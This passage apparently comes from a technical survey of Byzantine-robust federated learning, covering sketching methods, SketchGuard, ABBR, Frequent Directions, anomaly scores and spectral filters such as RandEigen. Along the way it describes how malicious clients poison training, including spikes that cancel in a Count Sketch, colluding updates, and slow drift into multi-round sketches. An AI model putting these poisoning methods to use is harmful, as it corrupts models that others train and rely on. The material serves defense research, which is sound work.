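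An attacker who doesn't know the seed can still guess which spikes will cancel. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, calculate that two large opposite spikes in a vector cancel in a Count Sketch with probability 1/(2k). With k = 4,096, this is 1 in 8,192. If the ten Byzantine clients in system A each add such spikes to the honest mean, using different coordinates, one succeeds about every 820 rounds on average. Krum would probably select that vector, because its sketch would match that of the honest mean, which has a very low score. A single such round could ruin the model. PDR's denser matrix makes this attack practically impossible, because the spikes would have to cancel in hundreds of outputs. A server that uses Count Sketch can guard against the attack by computing the selected vector's exact distances, which takes one more pass over G, and rejecting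 the vector if its true score is much higher than the estimate.

### Comparing sketches before sending models

PDR saves computation but no traffic, since clients upload their full updates before the server shortens them. Rangwala and colleagues use sketches to save traffic in training without a server, where each client exchanges models directly with its neighbours in a network. Their method, SketchGuard, adds a screening step to an existing filter, mainly BALANCE, in which a client accepts a neighbour's model only if it lies within a certain distance of its own. With BALANCE alone, a client has to receive each model before it can reject it, so a client with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 GB per round.

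A round of SketchGuard works as follows:

1. Each client trains its model and publishes a commitment, a cryptographic hash that fixes the model without revealing it.
2. Once the commitments are in, the clients obtain a new random seed, either from a public source of randomness or by combining random numbers of their own.
3. Each client computes a Count Sketch of its model with that seed and sends it to its neighbours.
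4. Each client compares the sketches with its own and downloads full models only from the neighbours that pass.
5. It checks that each downloaded model matches its commitment and its sketch, and applies BALANCE's exact distance test. It bans any neighbour whose model does not match the sketch.
6. It averages the accepted models with its own.

The server in PDR can keep its seed secret, but here every client needs the seed to compute its own sketch. The seed doesn't have to stay secret, because clients commit to their models before they learn it and can't change them afterward. Both methods need a fresh seed for every round.

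Rangwala and colleagues tested the method without each safeguard, using 50 clients and sketches of 400 numbers on a set of handwritten characters. When attackers knew the seed in advance and clients relied on the sketches alone, the error rate reached 98% with 40% Byzantine clients. Adding the exact test reduced the error to BALANCE's level, but clients then downloaded every malicious model in full, which eliminated the traffic savings.

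The exact test also matters when the seed is unpredictable. Attackers who placed their models 5% beyond the acceptance distance passed the sketch comparison 17.6% of the time. SketchGuard's error rate was 68% without the exact test and 29% with it, the same as BALANCE's. Taking the median estimate from five independent sketches reduced the pass rate to 3.4%.

With all the safeguards in place, SketchGuard's error rate was within 0.3 percentage points of BALANCE's on three image datasets. SketchGuard also has BALANCE's weaknesses. At the start of training, BALANCE's default setting lets a client accept any model whose distance from its own is at most twice the length of its own model. Attackers who stayed at 80% of the limit raised the error rate to 91%, with or without sketches.

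The savings depend on how many neighbours the filter rejects. With 30% Byzantine clients, SketchGuard moved 70% as many bytes as BALANCE if the filter rejected the attack, and as many if it did not. On simulated links, with 12 slow devices and 8 cloud machines, a round took 21 seconds with SketchGuard and 29 with BALANCE. SketchGuard's time fell to 17 seconds when clients could also fetch a model from another client that already had it. The commitment makes this relaying safe because it exposes any change to the model in transit. When nobody attacked, SketchGuard was 21% slower than BALANCE if clients did not relay models, and about as fast if they did.

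An earlier version of the paper reported up to 82% less computation, but that was relative to UBAR, a slower filter. Relative to BALANCE, the saving was 60%. It also reported 50–70% less communication, assuming that clients reject 50–70% of their neighbours. The current version needs 3.6 to 5.1 times as much computation as BALANCE, mainly because clients now check each accepted model against its commitment and sketch. The extra computation hardly matters on slow links. In the example with 299 neighbours, if clients reject half of them, computation rises from 25 to 89 seconds, but at 50 Mbit/s the round shortens from 191 to 95 minutes. Rangwala and colleagues estimate that SketchGuard saves time on any link slower than about 4 Gbit/s.

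### Accurate distances can still reject honest clients

A projection that preserves distances doesn't correct the errors that distance-based rules make on non-IID data. In the nine-client example, identical updates have identical sketches, so Krum still selects (1, 0) and ignores the three clients that sent (0, 1).

In experiments, uneven data reduced accuracy whether or not the updates were shortened. On TinyImageNet with 10% Byzantine clients, making the data more uneven lowered Krum's accuracy from 32.3% to 26.5% without PDR and from 32.9% to 25.5% with it. In tests by Rangwala and colleagues, going from nearly IID to highly uneven data raised the error rate from 26% to 49% for both BALANCE and SketchGuard. A larger k would not help, because it would only match the exact rule's choices more closely.

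Projection does reduce the computation needed for mixing, one of the remedies described earlier. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues propose a version of nearest-neighbour mixing that finds the neighbours from randomly projected updates. They say it reduces the server's computation from O(n²d) to O(n³ log n) without adding to the clients' work. In system C, n²d is 10 trillion and n³ log n is about 7 billion. But n³ log n does not depend on d, so it cannot include combining the full updates, which takes at least nd steps.

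How much time projection saves depends on the aggregation rule used after mixing. With Krum or the geometric median, the server can mix and aggregate the sketches, then compute a single weighted sum of the full updates. In system C, this takes about a second. With the trimmed mean, the server still needs 20 seconds to compute the full mixed updates, so projection reduces the total time by only about half.

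### Projecting updates that no server can read

Shortening the updates saves much more time when the updates are secret. Earlier systems split each update into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and gave one share to each of two servers. The servers can add shares without communicating, but they must exchange data each time they multiply two secret numbers. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system needed 14,840 seconds of server time, about four hours, for a single round with 32 clients and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

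The ABBR framework projects the shares before computing distances. One server picks a random seed and sends it to the other, and both generate the same projection matrix from it. Both servers can know the matrix because it reveals nothing about the updates. Because the projection is linear, each server can project its own shares without communicating with the other, and the results add up to the projected update.

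The servers then need only O(n² log n) secret multiplications to compute the distances, instead of O(n²d). In system A with k = 4,096, the number would fall from 31 billion to about 5 million. Once the filter has chosen which clients to keep, the servers add up the shares of those clients' full updates. ABBR also limits the norm of the accepted updates, in case an error in the estimated distances lets a malicious one through.

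ABBR assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and do not share what they learn with each other. The clients must not learn the seed before they submit their updates, for the same reason as in PDR.

### Training fewer parameters

Sketches shorten the vectors the server compares, but each accepted update still has d numbers. Adapter fine-tuning reduces d itself. The clients train and send only a small set of extra parameters, the adapter, and leave the original model unchanged, as in the system by Siddika and colleagues.

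A common kind of adapter represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. A full change to a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about a million numbers. Two thin matrices of 1,024 × 8 and 8 × 1,024 have 16,384 numbers in total, 64 times fewer. If the language model in system B has 24 layers, with adapters on two such matrices in each, the update has about 786,000 numbers instead of 345 million.

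| System B | Full model | Adapters only |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 1.38 GB | 3.1 MB |
| Upload at 1 MB/s | 23 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Update matrix G | 88 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Krum's matrix product | 2.8 s | 0.006 s |

At this size, the server can compute exact distances without a projection. Coordinate-wise rules work too, because each number is still a real parameter. No directions are hidden from the comparison, because the server applies only the numbers it has compared. But a small adapter cannot represent every change to the model, so accuracy may drop on tasks very different from the original training.

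Distances between adapters can mislead, because different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product. In the smallest case, each matrix is a single number. If one client sends (2, 3) and another sends (3, 2), both updates change the weight by 6, yet they are 1.4 apart. Their average, (2.5, 2.5), changes it by 6.25 instead of 6. The clients can avoid this by all fixing one matrix at the same values and training only the other. The change to the model is then linear in the numbers they send, so clients that make the same change send the same update, as long as the fixed matrix has full rank. This also halves the length of the update.

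## Keeping a Frequent Directions sketch and counting its memory

A random projection shortens every update but keeps all n of them. Frequent Directions instead replaces the n rows of G with ℓ rows of full length d, which approximately record the directions in which the updates vary most. Spectral filters use these directions to find suspect clients, and can get them from the sketch instead of the d by d covariance matrix. *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2012) introduced the method, and *Frequent Directions* (Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) proved sharper guarantees for it.

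The energy of G along a direction x (a vector of length 1) is ‖Gx‖², the sum of the squared components of the clients' updates along x. The total energy is the sum of the squared lengths of all the updates. The sketch B should have nearly the same energy as G along every direction.

### Insert, decompose, shrink

The server starts with ℓ rows of zeros and handles the updates as they arrive:

1. Put the new update into a row of zeros.
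2. If no row of zeros is left, take the singular value decomposition of the sketch. This replaces the rows by perpendicular ones, sorted from longest to shortest, without changing the energy along any direction.
3. Subtract the squared length of the shortest row from the squared length of every row. The shortest row becomes zero, which makes room for the next update.

Suppose ℓ = 2 and three clients send (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). Every pair of these vectors is perpendicular or parallel, so the arithmetic is easy.

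| Update | Squared lengths before shrinking | Subtracted | Sketch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 and 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 9 and 4 | 4 | (√5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 5 and 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |

G has an energy of 9 along the first axis and 5 along the second. The sketch has 4 and 0, so it underestimates both by 5.

Liberty adapted the method from an algorithm by Misra and Gries that finds the most frequent items in a long list using only a few counters. When every counter is in use, the algorithm lowers them all equally until one reaches zero and becomes free. An item that appears often enough cannot lose its counter. In the earlier example of nine honest clients, six sent (1, 0) and three sent (0, 1). A sketch with ℓ = 2 cancels one (1, 0) for every (0, 1) and ends as (√3, 0), whatever order the updates arrive in.

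### How large the error can be

Each shrinking step removes the same amount of energy along ℓ perpendicular directions, so no single direction can lose more than 1/ℓ of what the sketch loses in total. The sketch cannot lose more energy than G had. If Δ is the sum of all the amounts subtracted, then for every direction x

0 ≤ ‖Gx‖² − ‖Bx‖² ≤ Δ ≤ ‖G‖²/ℓ

where ‖G‖² is the total energy. In the worked case the total energy is 14 and ℓ is 2, so the bound is 7. The actual error is 5.

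Ghashami and colleagues tighten this bound for data that lie close to a few directions. The k strongest directions of G lose at most kΔ between them. The sketch loses at least ℓΔ altogether, so at least (ℓ − k)Δ must come from the energy outside those k directions. Let Gₖ be the best approximation of G that uses only k directions. Then for every k below ℓ,

Δ ≤ ‖G − Gₖ‖²/(ℓ − k)

With k = 1, the worked case has 5 units of energy outside its strongest direction, so the bound is 5/(2 − 1) = 5, which equals the actual error. Now suppose ten directions hold 90% of the energy in system C and ℓ is 100. The basic bound on the error is 1% of the total energy, and the sharper one is 0.11%.

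If the server projects the updates onto the sketch's k strongest directions, the energy it misses is at most ℓ/(ℓ − k) times the minimum possible with any k directions. Setting ℓ = k + k/ε therefore keeps the missed energy within a factor of 1 + ε of that minimum. Ghashami and Phillips first analysed this kind of error in *Relative Errors for Deterministic Low-Rank Matrix Approximations* (2013).

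The server should also keep a running total of Δ. This single number bounds the error for the updates the server received, and the bound requires no assumption about how the energy is distributed.

These guarantees use no randomness and hold for every G, so knowing how the sketch works doesn't help an attacker. With a random projection, a client that knows the projection in advance can hide changes from it. Feinberg, Chen and colleagues (2023) also prefer Frequent Directions in *Sketchy*, partly because random projections have some chance of failing.

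In Liberty's experiments, Frequent Directions was also more accurate than random methods at the same sketch size. He tested it on 10,000 by 1,000 matrices that combined a signal with noise. In the example he describes in detail, where the signal had 50 dimensions, all three random methods did worse at small sizes than a sketch of all zeros, while Frequent Directions did not.

### When honest updates are mostly noise

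The guarantee is less helpful when the energy of G is spread evenly. Suppose, as in the earlier attacks, that honest noise is spread over many parameters. After the server subtracts a reference such as the previous round's output, the honest updates in system C are nearly perpendicular, each with a squared length of about V. With ℓ = 100, the basic algorithm fills up after 100 updates and subtracts about V from the squared length of every row, which leaves almost nothing. The same happens with each further hundred, so a sketch of 1,000 honest updates would take up 4 GB and retain very little of them.

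Colluders stand out against this noise if they move far enough in one direction. If all 100 Byzantine clients in C send the same vector at distance δ from the honest mean, they contribute an energy of 100δ² in that direction. The other 900 clients contribute about 900V in other directions, so Δ is at most 900V/99, or about 9V. The colluders' direction is certain to stay in the sketch if δ is above 0.3 standard deviations. In the exact covariance matrix, it would exceed the noise at 0.1 standard deviations.

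Colluders can also attack the sketch itself. If the 100 Byzantine clients in C instead send very long, mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, these push the honest updates out of a sketch with ℓ = 100. When the last one arrives, all 100 rows are about equally long, so the shrinking step erases the attackers' vectors too. The bound permits this because their vectors make up nearly all of the total energy.

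The server can limit the damage by clipping every update to a maximum length before inserting it and by choosing ℓ well above f. With ℓ = 200 and k = 100, the sharper bound excludes the attackers' directions and again limits the error to about 9V.

### Time, and the factor of two

Decomposing a sketch of ℓ rows takes O(dℓ²) time. The basic algorithm does this for almost every update, so n updates take O(ndℓ²). Ghashami and colleagues reduce the total to O(ndℓ) by giving the sketch 2ℓ rows and subtracting the squared length of row ℓ instead of that of the last row. Each decomposition then frees ℓ + 1 rows, so the server decomposes the sketch only once every ℓ + 1 updates. The guarantees stay the same, and the memory doubles but remains O(ℓd).

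In system C with ℓ = 100, the basic algorithm needs about 900 decompositions and the buffered one needs nine, including a last one to reduce the sketch to its final size. On the server assumed earlier, these decompositions take around six minutes for the basic algorithm and 11 seconds for the buffered one, while Krum's matrix product takes 20 seconds.

These times assume a shortcut that Liberty describes, in which the server multiplies the sketch by its transpose, decomposes the resulting small matrix, and uses the decomposition to rotate the long rows. Liberty notes that this method is numerically unstable and usually inadvisable, but that the loss of precision may not matter because the sketch is approximate anyway.

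Liberty's original paper avoids the extra memory by keeping ℓ rows and subtracting the squared length of a row further up, such as row ℓ/3. This frees two thirds of the rows at once but makes the basic bound three times as large. *Learning-Augmented Frequent Directions* (2025) treats the number of rows m and the position τ of the subtracted row as separate settings. The error depends on τ, the memory depends on m, and the gap between m and τ determines how often the server must decompose the sketch. An operator should check whether a library uses "sketch size" to mean m or τ.

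The average time per update is O(dℓ), but an update that triggers a decomposition takes much longer. If the server can't tolerate these delays, it can keep two buffered sketches, insert updates into one while it decomposes the other, and merge them at the end. This doubles the memory again, to 4ℓ rows.

*Even Simpler Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2022) gives a shorter proof in which the updates arrive in batches. A server can therefore insert all the updates received since its last decomposition without losing the sharper guarantee.

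### Counting the memory

The sketch sizes below are 256 for system A, 512 for system B and 100 for system C. Mishra recommends 256 for image models and 512 for transformers.

| System | d by d covariance | G | Gram matrix | ℓ | Sketch | Buffered sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 PB | 5 GB | 10 KB | 256 | 26 GB | 51 GB |
| B | 476 PB | 88 GB | 16 KB | 512 | 707 GB | 1.4 TB |
| C | 0.4 PB | 40 GB | 4 MB | 100 | 4 GB | 8 GB |

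The server never needs to build the covariance matrix, because G contains the same information. A sketch's size should therefore be compared with G's, although papers on sketching usually compare it with that of the covariance matrix, which is far larger than any of the sketches. In system B, G has only 64 rows, so a sketch with 512 rows is eight times as large. At most 64 of its rows would ever be in use, so the algorithm would never subtract anything, and the sketch would hold a rotated copy of G and 448 rows of zeros.

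A sketch therefore saves memory within one round only if ℓ is well below n, or well below n/2 with the buffer. The range is narrower still because ℓ must also exceed f. With ℓ = 2f and a buffer, the sketch has 4f rows, which take 4 GB instead of 5 GB in A and 16 GB instead of 40 GB in C. In B they take 88 GB, which saves nothing.

The server also has to receive the updates as a stream and discard each one after inserting it into the sketch. If it keeps G, it can find the directions exactly from the Gram matrix GGᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as GᵀG (9 and 5 in the worked case). Each direction is a weighted sum of the updates, with weights from the corresponding eigenvector of GGᵀ. Keeping G on disk gives the sketch no advantage either, because the server can compute the Gram matrix in blocks of columns with very little working memory.

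Ghashami and colleagues prove that any method with the same guarantee as Frequent Directions needs memory at least proportional to dℓ, so no other sketch could use much less space.

Sketches can be merged, which helps when several regional servers each collect updates from their own clients. The central server stacks the regional sketches and shrinks the result back to ℓ rows, and the guarantee still holds. Again, a sketch is smaller than the updates only if ℓ is less than the number of updates the server collects. If ten servers in system C each collect 100 updates, a sketch with 100 rows is as large as the updates. With ℓ = 20, each server would send 0.8 GB instead of 4 GB.

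### Sketching layer by layer

The server can also sketch each layer separately. If system B has 24 layers of equal size, a row for one layer takes 58 MB, a sketch with ℓ = 512 takes 29 GB, and the corresponding part of G takes 3.7 GB. Splitting the model shrinks the sketch and G by the same factor, so the sketch is still eight times as large as the part of G it summarizes. If the server keeps the sketches of all the layers at once, the total is 707 GB again.

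Processing one layer at a time reduces memory use if all the clients upload one layer before they start on the next. The exact method still needs less memory in that case. The server can compute each layer's Gram matrix from 3.7 GB of data and add the 24 small matrices to get the Gram matrix of the whole update. It would need the layers again to average the accepted clients' updates, unless it chooses which clients to accept layer by layer.

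Feinberg and colleagues save far more memory by using the shape of each layer. Their optimiser, Sketchy, uses Frequent Directions to sketch the covariance of the gradients, which it needs to set its step sizes. For a 4,096 by 1,024 weight matrix, each row of an ordinary sketch has 4.2 million numbers, so 256 rows take 4.3 GB. Sketchy instead keeps one sketch of how the gradient varies across the matrix's rows and another of how it varies across its columns. The first has 256 rows of 4,096 numbers and the second has 256 rows of 1,024, so together they take 5 MB.

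This saving loses information that a server could use to find attackers. The two small sketches describe the rows and columns separately, so they don't record the energy along each direction of the whole update. Feinberg and colleagues tested the sketches for training speed and quality, not for finding suspect clients.

### Sketching across rounds

A sketch is more useful when it covers many rounds, because its size stays the same while the number of updates grows. In system B, a buffered sketch with ℓ = 512 is as large as the updates from 16 rounds. After 100 rounds, the server would have received 8.8 TB of updates, but the sketch would still take up 1.4 TB.

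Older rounds gradually stop being useful. Feinberg and colleagues found that most of the energy in each layer's gradients lay in a few directions, but that these directions changed during training. Sketchy therefore multiplies the old energies by a constant slightly below 1 at each step. With a constant of 0.9 per round, the sketch would cover roughly the last ten rounds. That is 640 updates in B, fewer than the 1,024 rows in the buffered sketch, so storing all the updates would take less memory than sketching them. With a constant of 0.99, the sketch would cover about 6,400 updates.

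*Scaling Federated Linear Contextual Bandits via Sketching* (2026) uses Frequent Directions over many rounds in a related problem, the contextual bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The clients and the server keep sketches of the choices made so far because maintaining the full matrix would take too much computation and communication.

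When a sketch covers many rounds, attackers can push slightly in the same direction in every round until that direction becomes one of the strongest in the sketch and their later updates look normal. The server can reduce this risk by inserting only the updates it has accepted, but malicious updates that stay below the acceptance threshold will still enter the sketch.

### Scoring a client against the sketch

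In general, each row of a sketch mixes many clients' updates. In the worked case, the sketch ends with the row (2, 0), which no client sent. Removing a suspicious row would therefore not remove a client, so the server has to compare each client's update with the directions the sketch retained.

*Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching* (Sharan, Gopalan and Wieder, 2018) analyses two scores for this purpose. Let v₁ to vₖ be the k strongest directions and σ₁² to σₖ² the energies along them.

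- **The projection distance** of an update x is the part of its squared length that lies outside these directions, ‖x‖² − (x·v₁)² − … − (x·vₖ)².
- **The leverage score** looks inside them. It is (x·v₁)²/σ₁² + … + (x·vₖ)²/σₖ², which is high if a single client accounts for much of the energy along a retained direction.

In the worked case with k = 1, the projection distances of the three clients are 0, 4 and 1, and the sketch gives them exactly because its direction, (1, 0), is correct. The exact leverage scores are 1, 0 and 0, because the first client supplies all the energy along the first axis. The sketch gives the first client a score of 9/4 = 2.25, since it records an energy of 4 instead of 9. The running total Δ bounds this error, because the true energy lies between 4 and 4 + Δ = 9, so the true score lies between 1 and 2.25. Feinberg and colleagues similarly add the total subtracted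 amount back in their optimiser.

Like the distance-based rules, these scores can single out honest clients. In the nine-client example, the retained direction is (1, 0), so the three honest clients that sent (0, 1) have a projection distance of 1, and the other six have a distance of 0.

The usual way to compute the scores is with a second pass over the data. *SAGE* (2025), a method for choosing useful training examples, sketches every example's gradient in one pass, then computes each gradient again and scores how well it agrees with the others. A federated server can't recompute a client's update, so it must either have stored G, which makes the sketch unnecessary, or ask every client to upload again, which doubles the upload time. With a second upload, the server would also have to check that each client sent the same update both times, for example with commitments like those in SketchGuard.

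### Scoring on arrival

The server can avoid the second pass by scoring each update on arrival against the directions retained from earlier updates. If the update passes, the server adds it to a running total and to the sketch, then deletes it. In system C with ℓ = 100, this takes about 8 GB of memory. Huang and Kasiviswanathan proposed a similar one-pass detector for general data, according to the abstract reproduced by Nuit Blanche (2014). Their detector keeps an approximate set of main directions and tests how well they can reconstruct each new row.

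If the server scores clients as they arrive, their scores depend on the order of arrival. Suppose the three minority clients in the nine-client example arrive first and the server inserts every update. The sketch then retains (0, 1), and the first three majority clients each have a projection distance of 1. Inserting their updates cancels the minority's energy and leaves the sketch empty, so the fourth majority client also scores 1. Only the last two majority clients score 0. If the majority had arrived first, five of the six would have scored 0.

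An attacker who uploads quickly could exploit this. The server can start from the previous round's sketch, so that it has something to compare the first clients' updates with, and it can shuffle small groups of updates before processing them. But it cannot easily reverse a decision, because it no longer has the update.

Robust estimation in a single pass is possible under stronger assumptions. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that estimates a mean in one pass with memory nearly proportional to d, whereas earlier efficient methods had to store the whole dataset. The algorithm works in a version of Huber's contamination model, where each example comes from a mixture of a good distribution and a bad one. Honest clients with non-IID data don't fit this model because they do not share a single good distribution.

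### How well sketched scores match exact ones

Sharan and colleagues show that any sketch with a small enough error can replace the full covariance matrix. Let e be the sketch's error and g the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th largest energies. Their lemma implies that if e is at most g/6, the projection distance of an update x is wrong by at most 2√(e/g) · ‖x‖². The gap matters because a small error can swap two directions with nearly equal energy.

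For example, suppose one direction holds half of the total energy and the rest is spread thinly. To guarantee an error below 10% of ‖x‖² with k = 1, e must be at most g/400, which takes about 400 rows. Those rows would need 16 GB in system C, or 32 GB with the buffer. But the square root in the lemma is avoidable, because for two subspaces of the same dimension, an intermediate step of the lemma's proof already limits the error to e/(g − e) · ‖x‖². This bound requires only e ≤ g/11, which takes 12 rows.

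The guarantee for leverage scores has a similar form, but the required sketch size also depends on the ratio of the largest energy to the kth. Both guarantees cover every client individually and also hold when clients are scored on arrival. Sharan and colleagues prove that any such guarantee requires memory at least on the order of d, even with several passes.

They avoid this limit by shortening each row with a random projection, as in the previous section, and computing the scores from the short rows. The memory then barely depends on d, but the guarantee covers only the average error over all rows, so a few clients could still have badly wrong scores.

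Their experiments compared both approaches with exact scores on three public datasets. They labelled the 1% to 10% of rows with the highest exact scores as anomalies and measured how many of them the sketched scores recovered. The times below are for computing projection distances.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Exact | ℓ rows of full length | Shortened rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p53 mutants | 16,772 | 5,409 | 29.2 s | 6.9 s | 7.5 s |
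| Dorothea | 1,950 | 100,000 | 17.7 s | 9.9 s | 2.6 s |
| RCV1 | 80,442 | 47,236 | 39.6 s | 17.5 s | 20.8 s |

With ℓ around 10k, the F1 score was above 0.75 in most settings. This score combines the share of true anomalies found with the share of flagged rows that are true anomalies, and its maximum is 1. The full-length sketches were generally more accurate than the shortened rows. Results were best on p53 mutants, where ten directions hold 87% of the variance, and worst on RCV1, where a hundred directions hold only 15%.

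These results are indirect evidence for Frequent Directions. The full-length sketches in the experiments were random combinations of rows, because the available implementation of Frequent Directions did not seem to handle sparse data. Liberty's tests suggest that Frequent Directions would have been at least as accurate. The experiments also defined anomalies by the exact scores and included nobody trying to evade detection, so they measured how well a sketch reproduces those scores, not whether the scores catch attackers.

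If ℓ has to be about 10k, a buffered sketch smaller than G can track at most two directions in system A and three in system B, but almost 50 in system C.

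## Filtering by the directions of greatest variation

Colluding clients who keep their updates short must all push in the same direction to move the average far. This makes the updates vary more in that direction than honest noise would. A spectral filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes the clients furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction has unusually high variance. It then averages the remaining clients' updates.

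### One pass of the filter

Each pass has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the updates from every update.
2. Find the direction along which the results have the largest variance. This direction is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue.
3. Score each client by the size of its component in that direction.
4. Remove the clients with the highest scores.

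In the five-client example, where the Byzantine client sends (−56, −6), the mean is (−10, 0). The updates vary most along (0.99, 0.13), with a variance of 538. The honest clients score between 11 and 12.2, and the Byzantine client scores 46.4. After the server removes the Byzantine client's update, the largest variance in any direction is 0.25, and the average of the remaining four updates is the honest mean, (1.5, 1.5).

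More passes are needed because colluders can split into groups that push in perpendicular directions, and the top eigenvector may reveal only one group at a time.

As the previous section noted, the server can find these directions from the Gram matrix alone. It centres the matrix by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean. The top eigenvector of the centred matrix has one entry per client, and the absolute value of each entry is proportional to that client's score. To remove a client, the server deletes its row and column and centres the matrix again. It therefore reads G only twice, to build the Gram matrix and to form the final average, however many filtering passes it runs.

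### Why the error need not grow with d

Suppose a share p of the remaining clients are Byzantine, and their mean is at distance D from the honest mean. They shift the average by pD. They also add p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the two means. Let σ² be the variance of the honest updates in their most variable direction. If the filter stops only when the largest variance is at most cσ², then

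shift ≤ σ · √(c · p/(1 − p))

The bound on the shift does not depend on the number of parameters, d. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier filters set c between √20 and 9. With c = 9 and p = 0.2, the shift is at most 1.5σ. If the filter also removes a share q of the honest clients by mistake, their mean moves by at most σ√(q/(1 − q)), which does not depend on d either.

The medians have no such limit. Suppose honest noise is normal and independent in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ. If the ten Byzantine clients in system A send huge values in all coordinates, they move the coordinate-wise median to the 62.5th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.32σ too high. Over d = 25 million coordinates, these errors combine to 0.32σ√d, or about 1,600σ. The earlier attack moves the geometric median by 0.26 standard deviations of a whole update, which is 0.26σ√d, or about 1,300σ.

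The contrast is much weaker when d is far larger than n, as in federated learning. Lee and colleagues' bounds use the variance measured among the round's honest updates. The covariance of n − f updates has at most n − f − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to the spread s, so the largest is at least s/(n − f − 1). The geometric median's error is at most √(κs), which is at most √(κ(n − f − 1)) times the largest measured standard deviation. This factor is 17 in system A, 21 in B and 67 in C. In A, the attack just described moves the geometric median by only about 1.6 of these measured standard deviations. The full √d penalty appears only when there are at least as many clients as parameters.

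### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen to remove two obstacles to using spectral filters. Earlier filters needed a threshold based on the honest variance, which the server does not know, and they computed eigenvectors of a d by d matrix. RandEigen works as follows:

1. It multiplies every update by a random matrix of normally distributed numbers, which shortens it from d numbers to k = 100 · ln d.
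2. It finds the top eigenvector of the short updates by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix. Each multiplication strengthens the component along the top eigenvector relative to the others.
3. It removes each client with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, so the client furthest out always goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the top eigenvalue changes by no more than 0.001% between passes, or only n − 5f clients remain, or it has made 2f passes.

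Attackers cannot stay just below a fixed threshold, because there isn't one. The running time grows with nd, apart from logarithmic factors.

The theorem requires f to be at most n/12. All three example systems exceed this limit, with Byzantine shares of 20%, 25% and 10%. The theorem bounds the expected error by √20 · (2n/f + 2) times the largest standard deviation among the honest updates. This bound does not depend on d, but it is large and grows as the number of attackers f decreases. The table compares it with the geometric median's bound at the largest f the theorem allows.

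| System | f | RandEigen's bound | Geometric median's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 121 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 123 | 17 |
| C | 83 | 117 | 67 |

By these bounds, the geometric median is better in all three systems, and RandEigen becomes better only at around 3,000 clients. This is probably due more to a loose constant in the theorem than to how the filter behaves.

The theorem also assumes that the honest updates are stable, meaning that leaving out a share of up to 5f/n of them changes their mean and variance only by a limited amount. With the constants that Lee and colleagues chose, every set of updates satisfies this condition. Leaving out 5/12 of the updates can move their mean by at most 0.85 of the largest standard deviation, and the assumption allows 4.5. The guarantee therefore still holds for non-IID data, but it is weaker because the largest standard deviation is bigger.

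According to the proof, the chance that projection changes a client's removal probability by 0.11 or more is at most 8/d^0.225. This bound is 17% in system A, which is not negligible.

### How RandEigen performed

The image tests used 100 clients and a network of about 262,000 parameters. The language test used 20 clients fine-tuning BERT to classify sentences by sentiment. The table shows accuracy with 20% of clients malicious, except in the rows without an attack. The "earlier filter" is a practical version of the original spectral filter, modified to work on 1,000 coordinates at a time.

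| Task and attack | Plain average | Earlier filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| MNIST, attack on the trimmed mean | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| MNIST, HiDRA | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HiDRA | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment, no attack | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Sentiment, HiDRA | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Nearly all of RandEigen's advantage comes from tests against HiDRA, an attack designed to stay just under the thresholds of earlier filters. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested is tailored too closely to those thresholds. Its failure against RandEigen therefore does not show that RandEigen would withstand an attack designed around RandEigen's own rules. Lee and colleagues report similar results with up to 33% malicious clients, well above the share the theorem covers. Above 33%, either accuracy fell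 or the attacks succeeded as often as they did without a defence.

On the image tasks, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per round, while the earlier filters took 32 to 42. In a separate timing test, the speed-up grew from about 15-fold at 1,000 dimensions to over 300-fold at about 9,000. The language-model timings are doubtful and should not count as evidence of how the method scales. BERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the image network, yet the earlier filters took about as long on it, and three of their six BERT times match those in the MNIST table to the hundredth of a second.

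The speed-ups are also measured against programs that build a covariance matrix. For the image network, computing the 100 by 100 Gram matrix takes about 5 billion operations, or 5 milliseconds on the server assumed earlier. The next table gives times for the example systems on that server, including the time to compute the final average.

| System | k | RandEigen's projection | Exact filter, Gram matrix | Count Sketch to k numbers |
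|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,703 | 4.3 s | 0.18 s | 0.1 s |
| B | 1,966 | 88 s | 3.7 s | 1.8 s |
| C | 1,612 | 33 s | 20 s | 0.8 s |

The exact filter is faster than RandEigen's projection in all three systems. For each number in G, the projection takes k multiplications and the Gram matrix takes n, so projecting is faster only with more than about 1,700 clients. A Count Sketch in place of the dense random matrix would be faster still, but RandEigen's proof does not cover that change, and a Count Sketch has the weakness against paired spikes described earlier.

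### Splitting the model into blocks

A covariance matrix for a whole model is too large to build, so practical versions of the filter split each update into blocks and filter each block separately. Each block keeps its guarantee, but if the error in each of b blocks can reach ε, the error in the whole update can reach √b · ε. With blocks of 1,000 coordinates, the factor √b is 158 in system A, 587 in B and 100 in C. The coordinate-wise median is the extreme case, with one coordinate per block and a factor of √d.

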